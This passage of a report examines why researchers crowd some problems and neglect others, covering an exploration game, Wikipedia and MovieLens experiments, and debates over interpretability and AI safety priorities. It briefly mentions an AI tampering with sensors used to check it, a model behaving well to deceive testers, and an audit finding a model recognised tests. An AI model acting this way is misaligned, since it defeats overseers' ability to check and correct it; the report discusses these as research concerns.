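| Nothing known, and they explore all five projects | 3.60 | 11.04 | 14.64 |
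| One project known to be worth 6, and everyone takes it twice | 6.00 | 6.00 | 12.00 |
| The same, but one agent explores alone (her payoff) | 3.60 | 7.80 | 11.40 |
| The same, but all five explore the hidden projects | 3.60 | 11.31 | 14.91 |
| The same, but four explore and one takes the 6 (the fifth agent's payoff) | 6.00 | 11.31 | 17.31 |

The last row shows why the agents don't simply agree to explore. An agent who stays with the known project while the others search benefits from their discoveries without giving up any payoff, which is called free-riding. A lone explorer gives up 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 in the first period and raises the average second-period payoff by 1.8 for every agent, including herself. The group gains 5 × 1.8 = 9, but she receives only 1.8 of it.

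The fall from 14.64 to 12 understates the harm in this example, because 14.64 is an average that includes cases in which no project is worth 6. If one project is worth 6 and nobody knows it, each agent expects 15.39, so each would lose 3.39 by learning this true and useful fact.

The effect depends on the known project being moderately valuable. With the other numbers unchanged, a known project worth less than about 5.5 wouldn't stop an agent from exploring. If it were worth more than about 7.5, five agents who all took it would do better than five who knew nothing. Hoelzemann and colleagues also point out that when great discoveries are very rare, the group is better off with the known project. So when few people work on a problem, that may be the right number.

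A research topic with an established benchmark resembles the known project, since it offers a fairly reliable chance of a modest result. The model would then explain crowding on topics such as popular datasets without assuming that anyone is lazy or short-sighted. But it fits problems without a score less well, because agents in the model can see what a hidden project was worth once someone has tried it. If they couldn't, exploring would bring 3.6 in the first period and no useful information to anyone, so the explorer would go back to the known project and end with 9.6. Avoiding the hidden projects would then be best for the whole group, and paying people to explore them would be a waste until somebody found a way to judge the results.

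Strong rivalry would also change the prediction. If only three agents could profit from any one project, the other two would have to explore, and their chance of finding a 15 would rise from zero to 36 per cent. If only one could profit, the other four would explore all the hidden projects. Kitcher's chemists spread out for the same reason. In science as a whole, the rivalry seems fairly weak. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite Hill and Stein's finding that projects finishing second receive about 79 per cent as many citations as similar projects that finished first. Rivalry is much stronger in the NanoGPT speedrun, where submitting an idea that is already in the record program earns no new record.

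The prediction also depends on what people believe. If the agents thought that 23 per cent of hidden projects were worth 15, instead of the true 20 per cent, a lone agent would expect a small gain from exploring and would do it. Researchers who are a little too confident in their own ideas might therefore explore anyway. Pessimism makes people less likely to explore, and an outsider could easily mistake it for free-riding. Most of the researchers whom Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 had not heard of AI alignment, so they can't have been waiting for others to work on it.

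The model also assumes there are at least as many agents as projects, but a small field may leave problems untouched because it has too few people.

### Safety as a public good

People who expect safety to be neglected often argue that it is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a researcher would have to give up $100,000 in salary to work on a project that lowers the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in a million. If she values her own safety at $10 million per life, the reduction is worth $10 to her. Counting a hundred friends and relatives at a tenth of that rate brings the total to $110. If she considered only herself and people close to her, she would turn the project down, even though it would save 8,000 lives on average in a world of eight billion people.

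This argument also applies to published capabilities research. Anyone may copy the ideas in the speedrun's record table, so much of their value goes to strangers. Safety differs if its benefits are harder to sell. A company can charge for a more capable model, but it can't charge everyone who is alive because a disaster didn't happen. Researchers don't need to receive the full value of their work to choose it. They need a salary, some credit and perhaps the satisfaction of helping, any of which a funder or an employer could provide.

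Companies also have selfish reasons to make their products safe. Delaney and colleagues considered three: a better reputation, compliance with regulations and more useful products. RLHF, for example, made chatbots less likely to offend people and much better at following instructions. Work on robustness could let a company sell AI for surgery or driverless cars, where a rare failure can kill someone. Even interpretability, which few customers notice, may help a company recruit technical staff and understand how to improve its models.

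Delaney and colleagues expected these incentives to remain weak for research on model organisms, risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and new designs meant to be safe from the start. They also thought companies had less reason to study how to stop AI systems from seeking power, because some remedies would make the systems less able to pursue goals on their own, an ability that may be much of what customers want to buy. Their 2024 analysis rests on judgement rather than data about companies' decisions. It also deliberately leaves out the values of companies' leaders and staff, who may do more safety research than profit alone would justify.

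Private incentives can also favour weak safety work. A company benefits if it can say that its model passed a safety test, so Delaney and colleagues warn that it may design tests that are too easy. Paying an outside organisation to write the tests only partly solves this, because the company may prefer one with easier tests.

If the public-good argument is right, companies will pay for supervision methods that improve today's products and spend less on methods for systems that don't exist yet. Within research on human feedback, Delaney and colleagues likewise expected companies to favour techniques like RLHF over more speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The prediction would fail if customers or regulators began to demand evidence that people could supervise the next generation of systems, or if companies could no longer check their own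 models' work well enough to sell it.

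## Experiments on what people choose to work on

If the models are right, information and rewards change which problems people work on. Experimenters have tested this with students, film raters, Wikipedia editors and programmers in contests. No well-known experiment has tested it with AI researchers choosing their topics, so the evidence applies to them only by analogy.

### Five players and a ruby

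Hoelzemann and colleagues tested their streetlight model in December 2024 on 180 people, recruited mainly from students in Vienna. The participants played an online game in groups of five for 20 rounds, which gave 720 group rounds in all.

In every round, a group searched five mountains for gems. Each mountain had a 60 per cent chance of hiding a topaz, a 20 per cent chance of hiding a ruby and a 20 per cent chance of hiding a diamond. In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. The players chose twice, under the same rules as the agents in the model, so any number of them could take the same gem. In two thirds of the rounds, the group could see inside one mountain from the start.

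If that mountain held a ruby, taking it twice paid 12 and exploring alone paid 11 on average, so the model predicts that all five players take the ruby and nobody finds a diamond.

The players crowded onto the ruby, though less than the model predicts. Groups that saw a ruby earned about 5 per cent less than groups that saw nothing, and in rounds with a diamond, they were 56 per cent less likely to find it. Seeing a topaz made no measurable difference, and seeing a diamond helped a great deal.

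The chance of finding a diamond did not fall to zero, so some players must have explored when it was not in their own interest. They may have been curious or miscalculated. Earnings fell much less than discoveries did, because a ruby taken twice still pays fairly well. A research field in the same position could look productive while missing most of its best results.

Hoelzemann and colleagues also limited how many players could profit from one mountain. The table gives the effect of showing a ruby compared with showing nothing.

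| Players who could profit from one mountain | Group earnings | Share of hidden mountains explored | Chance of finding a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | About 5% lower | 38.6 points lower | 56% lower |
| Three | No significant change | About 20 points lower | 24.5 points lower |
| One | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

The 24.5-point fall is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it could easily be due to chance. The general pattern fits the model, but part of it follows from the rules of the game, which force some players to look elsewhere.

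Hoelzemann and colleagues attribute the lost discoveries to free-riding. Caution may also have contributed, since a player who dislikes risk would take the ruby even when playing alone. Someone trying to steer researchers would need to reward free-riders for exploring, but might only need to guarantee cautious people an income if the search fails.

### Promising genes and late discoveries

The same team looked for this pattern in genetics, where scientists choose which of more than 19,000 human genes to test for a link to a disease. A moderately promising gene corresponds to the ruby. One such gene was APOA1, which a 1982 study linked to Tangier disease, a condition that leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. Other researchers followed up on that link, and nobody established until 1999 that mutations in a different gene cause the disease. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder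 of the colon, found only weak links. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

To find out whether such cases were typical, Hoelzemann and colleagues studied 5,519 diseases, using a database of gene research from 1980 to 2019. The database scores each link between a gene and a disease by the strength of the published evidence. They counted the top 10 per cent of links as breakthroughs, the next 30 per cent as middling and the rest as weak. They compared diseases whose strongest link by 2000 was middling with diseases whose strongest link was weak.

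Hoelzemann and colleagues report that diseases with a middling lead were less likely to see a later breakthrough, and saw one later, despite their better start. The paper gives two estimates of each effect. The difference in likelihood is 16 percentage points in the abstract and 11 in the detailed results, and the delay is 2.8 years in the introduction and 1.7 in the results. The larger figures may come from a different sample, since the introduction counts only 3,864 diseases.

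Diseases with middling leads may also have been harder to solve. To account for this, the team looked at the many human genes that have a counterpart in mice. Scientists tend to study these genes first because experiments on mice are cheaper and raise fewer ethical objections. Genes with a mouse counterpart appear in publications 2.6 years earlier than other genes. The share of these genes that turn out to be middling leads varies by disease. It was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Scientists who study a disease like Tangier are therefore more likely to come across a middling lead early because of which genes are convenient to study in mice, not because of how hard the disease is.

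Economists call such an accident an instrumental variable. If it affects later discoveries only through the early leads, then comparing diseases that have many middling mouse genes with diseases that have few shows the effect of those leads. In this comparison too, middling leads reduced breakthroughs and the number of new genes scientists explored, and they lengthened the delay.

The condition may not hold. If more of a disease's convenient genes are middling, fewer of them may be excellent, which would lower the chance of a breakthrough wherever scientists looked first. The scores also depend partly on how many sources support a link, so a gene may count as middling because scientists kept studying it.

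In another comparison, which does not depend on mice, the team followed each disease from year to year and found that exploration of new genes fell by 24 per cent of its average level after the first middling lead, with no sign of a decline beforehand. Exploration also fell for diseases closely related to one with a known breakthrough, where scientists had good reason to think that a better gene existed. This makes it less likely that scientists stopped looking because there was nothing left to find.

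Competition seemed to help, as it had in the game. A middling lead cut the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points among the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead scientists, but made no significant difference among the quarter with the most. But a crowded field also has more people available to study unlikely genes, so the number of scientists may matter more than the rivalry between them.

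*Open Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) studied a programming contest, which is closer to AI work. It compared contestants who could see one another's solutions during the contest with contestants who could not. Early sharing helped people improve existing approaches but narrowed the range of approaches they tried. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite this work when they suggest delaying the release of early results unless a project looks outstanding. In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, every record program is public, which lets entrants build on each other's ideas but probably discourages them from starting afresh.

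### How many films other people have rated

Information about other people can also change how much someone contributes. *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities* (Chen, Harper and colleagues, 2010) tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films based on users' ratings.

MovieLens had neglected tasks of its own. *Pulp Fiction* had nearly 50,000 ratings, while more than a fifth of the films had fewer than 40, too few for accurate recommendations. A rating for a rarely rated film therefore helped other users more than another rating for a popular one. The site also needed people to add and check entries in its film database. Users had called this work boring, and it took a typical user 90 seconds per entry, compared with 9 seconds to rate a popular film.

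In the summer of 2005, Chen and colleagues sent a newsletter to 398 users who had agreed to take part in a study. One randomly chosen group learned how many films they had rated and how this compared with the median for people who had joined at about the same time. A second group received their own "net benefit" score and the average score. The score estimated what users got out of the site minus the time and effort they put in. The control group learned only about their own ratings of comedies. All three versions of the newsletter had links for rating popular films, rating rare films and updating the database.

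Users who learned that they were below the median rated 530 per cent more films in the month after the newsletter than in the month before, while those above the median rated 62 per cent fewer. The increase was significantly larger than the change among similar users in the control group, but the decrease was not. The heaviest raters may have been returning to normal after an unusually busy month.

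The net benefit message is more relevant to neglected work. Users who learned that they got more than the average out of the site made 94 per cent of the database updates in their group. They may have felt that they owed the site something, as Chen and colleagues' model of fairness would predict. But the researchers randomized only who received the message, and users with high scores already differed from users with low ones. For rare films, the researchers could compare users with the control group, and they found no significant effect.

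The message about ratings may even have drawn people away from the database. Users who received it made fewer updates than the control group, though the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.09). Chen and colleagues suggest that the control group, with no comparison to think about, paid more attention to the new database feature. The result also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which people do less of one task when another starts to count for more. A public table of who has published the most safety papers could similarly draw people away from safety work that does not lead to papers.

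### Asking people to do a particular task

The MovieLens newsletter left users to decide what to do about the comparison. Cosley, Frankowski and colleagues (2007) made specific requests instead. Their program, SuggestBot, recommended Wikipedia articles that needed work and were similar to ones each editor had already edited. Personal suggestions led to roughly four times as many edits as random ones. According to Chen and colleagues, the result was significantly more work in total, so the suggestions apparently increased editors' effort rather than only shifting it to different articles.

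SuggestBot could help only editors who were willing to use it. In *The diffusion of a task recommendation system to facilitate contributions*, Yuan, Cosley and colleagues later studied records of Wikipedia activity and found that both personal characteristics and social ties influenced who adopted it. The fourfold difference is therefore evidence about editors who were open to suggestions, and only weak evidence about those who would have ignored them.

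In an earlier MovieLens experiment, which Chen and colleagues summarise, Beenen and colleagues (2004) found that users contributed more when they had specific, challenging goals and when a message reminded them that their contribution was unique. A general appeal for more safety research contains no specific goal and no reminder that the reader's contribution is unique, so a researcher who agrees with it can reasonably assume that someone else is better placed to respond.

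Matching requests to people's past work is less useful for neglected problems, because few people have done anything similar. A program that used only our hobbyist's speedrun entries would send her more work on training speed. To draw her to the supervision question, somebody would have to notice which part of it uses skills she already has, perhaps writing the code that runs the stand-in experiments.

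People care about how they work as well as what they work on. In *High Incentives, Sorting on Skills – Or Just a "Taste" for Competition?* (2011), another study by Boudreau and Lakhani, some programmers in an algorithm contest got to compete the way they preferred, either alone or in a team. They put in more effort than equally skilled programmers whom the organisers had placed without regard to preference. Everyone worked on the same problem, so the study does not show that a preferred arrangement can draw people to a problem they would otherwise avoid. But it suggests that organisers could get more work on a dull problem by letting people choose whether to work alone or in a team.

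### Stars for newcomers and badges for regulars

In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) studied whether recognition alone could keep volunteers working. She set up an award for new editors of the German-language Wikipedia, with the backing of several respected members of the community. Each month she screened out vandals, advertisers and other newcomers who clearly didn't deserve an award. From the remaining 370 or so, she chose 150 at random to receive an "Edelweiss with Star", which was a picture and a short text on the editor's discussion page and a place on a public list of winners. The award brought no money, and it was unlikely to help anyone's career because most editors use pseudonyms.

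The study covered 4,007 newcomers in eleven monthly rounds between September 2012 and July 2013. In the month after the award, 42 per cent of the winners were active, compared with 35 per cent of the others. The gap narrowed to 26 per cent against 23 per cent in the fourth quarter after the award and was no longer significant by the fifth. Some winners came back only to say thank you, but the gap in the first month was still five percentage points when Gallus excluded edits to the award's page and to people's own pages.

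Gallus mainly measured whether people stayed rather than which topics they chose, but she also looked at the less visible work of running Wikipedia. In the first month, 8 per cent of the winners and 6 per cent of the others contributed to pages on its rules and administration. For pages where editors discuss articles and coordinate, the figures were 19 and 13 per cent, though thank-you notes may account for some of that difference. Recognition for any kind of contribution seems to have made a few people more willing to do this kind of work, perhaps because they had begun to see themselves as members of the community.

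The result is less certain than its size suggests. Earlier research by Restivo and van de Rijt warned that rewards could drive away editors who were not yet well established. Gallus also cautions against concluding too much from one experiment. She calculates that someone who thought such awards had a 1 in 20 chance of working should now put the chance at about even.

The winners did not know that they would receive an award, or that chance had played a part. A surprise award can encourage people to continue, but to attract them to a problem, an organiser has to announce the reward in advance. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow does this with badges, which users earn for doing a certain amount of a particular activity. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013) found in *Steering User Behavior with Badges* that users did more of the activity as they approached the number they needed,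 and less once they had the badge.

This evidence is observational, because nobody withheld the badges from a random group. Users are also more likely to reach a target during a busy week than a quiet one, so activity would tend to peak around the day of the badge even if nobody cared about it. If the badges did cause the change, they shifted effort toward the activity they rewarded, but only until people earned them. The Wikipedia award shifted effort in this way only slightly.

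### Comparing information, requests and recognition

The sizes of these effects do not show which approach works best, because the experimenters counted different things and made different comparisons. The 530 per cent increase at MovieLens is a change from one month to the next among people who had been rating very few films. The 20 per cent increase in newcomers who stayed at Wikipedia is a difference between two random groups.

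Asking why a problem is neglected helps show what could draw people to it. Most of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 had never heard of AI alignment, so an award for work on it would not have reached them, though information might have. Someone who has heard of the problem but can't see where to start may benefit more from being asked to do one well-defined piece of it. Recognition seems best suited to a field that people try and then leave.

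Information is also the riskiest of the three. In the gem game, one true fact made whole groups search less, and no request or award in these experiments did as much harm. A funder who publicises a fairly promising approach to a neglected safety problem may draw more people to the problem but stop them from looking for a better approach. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend paying for broad surveys that cover the whole range of possibilities instead of one part of it.

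### From nine-second ratings to years of research

A film rater can try a neglected task and give it up in under a minute. An AI researcher who changes topic loses far more time and output, so a message that persuades someone to rate a few more films is unlikely to persuade a researcher to switch. Students in the gem game could also switch mountains without losing anything, and they learned what every chosen mountain was worth as soon as the turn ended. Researchers who have spent years on a moderately good topic have more reason to stay, so crowding could be worse in research than in the game.

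Recognition might have a larger effect on researchers than on Wikipedia editors, because an award under a researcher's real name can help her get a job or a grant. Gallus deliberately ruled out this career benefit in her experiment. Its strength would depend on whether employers took the award seriously. The effect of recognition could also be smaller, since a researcher with several publications may be less pleased by a little praise than someone who has just made a first Wikipedia edit. Gallus warns that awards lose their value if organisers hand out too many.

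The people who took part in these studies were not typical even of their own communities. Chen and colleagues invited 1,966 MovieLens users, and the 398 who agreed had rated significantly more films than those who did not. The researchers concluded that their results apply to increasing contributions from active users, not to attracting new ones. Most efforts to help a neglected research problem have to attract new people.

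The gene study avoids several of these difficulties because it follows professional scientists over decades as they choose real topics, with their careers at stake. But nobody randomly assigned their early leads, so the study's conclusions depend on the assumption about mice. The randomized experiments are more reliable evidence of cause, but the choices they test are less like the decisions this report is about.

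An experiment on AI researchers could be fairly cheap. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, language researchers seemed to misjudge what others in their field valued. A conference could ask its authors which topics they think deserve more work, tell a random half of them what the others answered, and compare what the two halves submit over the next three years.

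## The dispute over why interpretability attracts so many safety researchers

Interpretability has more papers at the main machine-learning conferences than any other safety subject. Safety researchers disagree about why, and have argued mostly on LessWrong and similar forums. Many of them know the people and jobs involved, but their posts are first-hand accounts rather than measurements, and some of them have a stake in the answer.

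In 2024, one forum writer compared interpretability with the space race. The writer had been surprised that space spending peaked at 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget, until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The writer suspected that companies like interpretability for a similar reason, because seeing inside a model may help them improve it. Critics disputed the history, and one pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles and that NASA tended to adapt rockets the military already had. Others said interpretability was popular because its projects are well defined, because it leads to good jobs, or because academics and managers find it easy to understand.

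### Better products

If companies support interpretability because it improves their products, they should do more of it than other researchers, and some products should have improved. Publications give little support to the first prediction. Mechanistic interpretability made up 24 per cent of the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, while interpretability of all kinds made up 28 per cent of safety papers at the conferences. Most of those conference papers have no known link to a safety organisation or leading AI company. The comparison is rough, because the company category is narrower and companies may keep their most useful results secret.

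The writer's evidence of better products was Hyena, a language-model design meant to handle long texts with less computation. Its developers had used tests from mechanistic interpretability to evaluate such designs. One participant replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that would not have happened anyway. Another thought that Chris Olah, an interpretability pioneer, had probably improved how many engineers think about models, much as a good textbook would. The sceptic answered that companies tend to underfund benefits this diffuse because nobody can trace them to a particular piece of work. That is a good reply, since a benefit can be large without being the reason a company pays for the research.

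RLHF shows how fast a safety method can spread once it improves products. The table uses yearly preprint counts from *A genealogy of AI safety*.

| Year | Interpretability | RLHF | All safety research | Interpretability as a share of all safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 25 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 43 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 275 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 1,010 | 2,191 | 12% |
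| 2025 | 657 | 1,777 | 3,813 | 17% |

Preprints on RLHF rose 71-fold in four years. Those on interpretability rose about tenfold, slightly less than safety research as a whole. By this count, interpretability's share of safety research fell until 2024 and then partly recovered, contrary to the view in the space-race comparison that it was increasingly dominating the field. The shares are approximate because each column comes from a separate keyword search, so the safety total may not include every interpretability paper. The interpretability search was also narrow, covering mechanistic interpretability, probing (training a small classifier to read information from a model's internal signals) and sparse autoencoders (which split those signals into parts that people can try to name).

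Companies may still be investing in interpretability for its future uses. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes how developers now train a model, test it, adjust the setup and start again, and sets out the company's hope of steering a model while it trains. *A genealogy of AI safety* records $50 million of venture capital for Goodfire, compared with about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability research. Investors expect a return, so some of them must think interpretability will prove useful in products. But Goodfire was founded in 2024, a year after interpretability overtook adversarial robustness at the conferences, so its investors can't have started the rise. The grant figure leaves out what large companies spend on their own interpretability teams, which may be much more.

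### Well-defined projects and quick feedback

The participant who doubted that interpretability had advanced capabilities thought people chose it because they could make progress on a well-defined project and soon find out whether it worked. This participant found most other approaches that might help with far more capable AI miserable to work on because they offer neither.

If this account is right, subjects that allow experiments on existing models should attract the most work. The four largest safety subjects at the conferences all allow such experiments, and they make up 73 per cent of the safety papers, while agent foundations makes up about 1 per cent. Control and model organisms fit less well. Researchers can study both on existing models but have published only 14 conference papers on them, though both subjects are young.

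Interpretability should also grow when good tools become free. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of trained sparse autoencoders that other researchers could use instead of training their own. From 2024 to 2025, the number of interpretability preprints grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.7 for safety preprints as a whole. The timing fits, but people could also have been drawn in by the several interpretability start-ups that opened in 2024, or by the attention Anthropic got that May for a version of Claude it had altered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

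### Skills and jobs

Another participant was confident that a fair number of young researchers choose interpretability because it trains them for ordinary machine-learning jobs, which pay extremely well. The same participant thought companies like to sponsor interpretability trainees because the companies know how to judge the work and may later move the trainees into capabilities research. Someone else doubted that Google DeepMind hires with this in mind but found it plausible for junior posts at Anthropic. A third person suggested instead that people who already like machine-learning engineering might choose the kind of safety research that most resembles it.

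If people choose interpretability for the job prospects, they should later move into capabilities work more often than other safety researchers do. Nobody in the discussion offered career figures, and a simple comparison could mislead. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with an engineering background eventually take an ordinary machine-learning job, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else, regardless of which safety subject they study first. If 80 per cent of interpretability researchers and 20 per cent of theorists started as engineers, then 52 per cent of the first group and 28 per cent of the second will end up in such jobs, even though the choice of subject made no difference. A fair test would compare people who had similar backgrounds when they chose their subject.

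Some people stay in interpretability and create jobs there. According to MATS, one scholar from its summer 2024 programme co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

### Academics and managers

A participant who had talked to a fair number of newcomers said that interpretability is easier to understand than most safety research and sounds less strange to academics and people who haven't thought much about alignment. If so, much of interpretability's growth should come from outside the established safety community. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that outsiders did write most of the new safety papers, but it did not break this down by subject.

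Academics may be less welcoming than this suggests. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. He was preparing for a meeting of academic and industry researchers organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, so at least two companies wanted academics involved.

Participants on both sides thought that research leaders at AI companies fund work that appeals to them, and that interpretability appeals to them more than philosophy because it looks like machine learning. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, publicly championed it in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. An older forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, called it probably the most broadly respected direction in the field, which can keep it popular but doesn't explain how it came to be respected.

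The publication figures fit the last three explanations better than the product explanation, but they can't distinguish between those three, because a small project on a real model gives quick feedback, teaches engineering and is easy for a manager to judge. The space-race writer replied at the time that ease of entry could well be the main cause, but in a later review of the post still thought that interpretability could do a lot to improve capabilities.

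### Wentworth on the streetlight

None of this settles whether so many people should choose interpretability. John Wentworth, a safety researcher who prefers theoretical approaches, thinks most of the field has chosen badly. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the park where he dropped them is too dark. He links to earlier essays to argue that the popular problems are the wrong ones, and tries to explain how people came to work on them.

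Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. In his example, Alice and Bob enter a training programme together. Alice studies how to get a model to reveal what it knows, realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems, gets some small results, and funders keep supporting him. If equal numbers of people start out like Alice and like Bob, and each year 40 per cent of the Alices and 80 per cent of the Bobs carry on, there are eight Bobs for every Alice after three years, even though nobody preferred the easier problem. Wentworth concedes that the easier problem could still be the right one under this model.

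Bob's problem, like our programmer's supervision question, belongs to scalable oversight. The supervision question offers hardly any feedback compared with the speedrun. But in Wentworth's terms it is under the streetlight, because the programmer can build a stand-in and get a result. People who disagree about whether the field chooses tractable problems may be comparing those problems with different things.

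Wentworth also describes a habit of flinching from hard problems. In his example, Carol works on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She can't see where to begin, so she goes back to something easier and later justifies this by saying, for example, that future AI systems will handle the hard part. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and letting them form a largely separate community.

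The flinching explanation is hard to test, because Wentworth would treat any defence Carol offered as a rationalisation. Later reviewers of the essay disagreed about it. One called much of what Wentworth criticised "correct prioritization by tractability" and said he was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. Another found the account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good judgement could do great work by following their curiosity.

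Leo Gao, commenting on the essay, argued that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. On that view, it does limited harm for many researchers to choose easier problems, as long as some keep working on the harder ones that matter. Under Wentworth's selection model, however, those are the people most likely to give up or lose their funding.

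### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thinks some safety research may do harm even when it succeeds. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't release an AI, or allow its release, while it was unsolved. An illegible problem is too obscure or too hard to grasp to make them delay the release. Legibility is different from tractability. Leaders may understand that a model could help someone build a weapon, while researchers have no idea how to prevent it.

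Suppose researchers need ten years to solve the legible problems and fifteen to solve the illegible ones. Companies release their AI once the legible problems are solved, which is five years too early. If more people work on the legible problems and solve them in eight years, the release comes seven years too early. If someone instead gets leaders to understand the illegible problems, the companies wait the full fifteen years. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and should take priority over working directly on either kind.

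*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists Dai's own candidates, including the possibility that AI will make attack easier than defence, the concentration of power in an economy whose members coordinate very well, and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy if people are to rely on them for safety research.

The argument assumes that leaders will hold back AI until the legible problems are solved. One commenter doubted this, because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" scandal involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. If companies will release their AI in eight years regardless, solving the legible problems by then is useful and does not bring the release forward. The commenter also suspected that many obscure problems are neglected for good reason, and that most of the philosophical ones could wait if people could correct an AI after building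 it. Dai describes a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve some legible problems first. For instance, RLHF on current models could teach researchers things they need to know to supervise more capable ones.

Interpretability can do well by Dai's standard when it makes an obscure problem easy to see. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes an Anthropic method that turns a model's internal signals into readable text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method indicated that the model recognised a test in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts, but suspected a test in under 1 per cent of real use. A manager who had never wondered whether models behave differently when tested could understand that result.

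### The case for choosing problems with feedback

Defenders of tractable problems reply that researchers who get no results can't tell their good ideas from their bad ones. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that almost all progress in deep learning came from experiments, often from crude tricks, and that progress in alignment will probably come the same way. One forum participant compared interpretability with the early days of the language model GPT-2, when nobody could tell whether its stories about unicorns were a step toward general AI or just an amusement. Another thought that alignment researchers spend too much time reasoning backwards from the final goal and should look for work that teaches them something now. This participant still agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

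Quick feedback on a small project doesn't guarantee that the larger programme is succeeding. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one sceptic complained that the work was not yet useful and failed to explain much of what models can do. In late 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had spent years trying to reverse-engineer models in detail, argued for what they called pragmatic interpretability. They proposed starting with a problem that matters for safety, choosing a task on which they could measure progress, and trying the simplest method first. They wanted more feedback that could show them if their favourite methods didn't work.

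*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to this approach, accepts that the approach can be useful but asks researchers to be honest about which score they are trying to improve. One of its examples is the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal signals. The oracle's answers may be useful without explaining how the other model works, and some may be made up.

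Researchers may never get timely feedback on some problems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an earlier essay by Wentworth, points out that trial and error won't work if AI suddenly becomes so capable that the first design has to be right, or if a model behaves well to deceive its testers. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the failures that matter most will appear in weaker systems while people can still fix them. People who expect this will want more experiments, and those who don't will worry that a model's test scores could improve while it learned to hide its aims.

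Interpretability belongs partly to both sides. It is one of the few ways to look for aims that a model's behaviour conceals. One participant thought it closer to the research Wentworth wants than to most work on current models. MATS puts the theory of mechanistic interpretability in the same track as agent foundations, which is for problems that experiments alone may not solve.

### How a test for adversarial attacks shaped the research

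Adversarial robustness, the largest safety subject before interpretability, shows what a convenient test can do to a problem. An attacker might alter an image so that a model misreads it. The usual test allows any change δ to the image that satisfies

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε,

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th colour value and ε is a small limit. When p is infinite, the left-hand side is simply the largest change to any one value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8, which is hard to see. The model's score is the share of images that it still classifies correctly under attack, so researchers can compare defences by a single number.

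*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) reports that most research on adversarial robustness used this kind of test by 2021. The conference count begins in 2019, when the test was already widely used, so it can't show how much of the subject's popularity came from the test.

The test captures part of the problem, since a model that fails on changes too small to see is plainly unreliable. But moving a picture of black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes the values at the edges by 255, about 32 times the limit, although a viewer would hardly notice. A model could score perfectly on the test and still misread the shifted picture. Hendrycks and colleagues gave more practical cases. Someone trying to get past a copyright filter can rotate the image, and a malicious program doesn't have to look like a harmless one as long as the detector misses it.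 The test can also overstate what attackers are able to do. Many successful attacks assume full access to the model, while outsiders can often only send it inputs and see what comes back.

Hendrycks and colleagues saw value in tractable problems. They chose four areas they considered ready for research and asked for more benchmarks. They thought simplified problems help drive progress, but advised researchers not to focus too heavily on any one of them. For robustness, they suggested adding attacks that people can see and attacks that the model's designers don't know about beforehand. Such tests are closer to what a real attacker would do, but they make scores harder to compare across papers, and easy comparison was much of the original test's appeal.

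Interpretability researchers now have benchmarks too. One is SAEBench, a 2025 test for sparse autoencoders that appears in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. SAEBench came too late to explain why interpretability became popular, but it could influence which interpretability problems people work on next.

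## Grants, prizes and changes of field in other sciences

Biomedical funders have spent decades trying to draw scientists to particular problems, and their records show who applied for the money and who didn't. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used data from the largest of these funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

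### NIH calls for research on set topics

Most NIH grants pay for projects that scientists propose themselves. The NIH also holds one-time competitions for research on a disease, population or method that it chooses, and usually sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied which scientists applied to these competitions.

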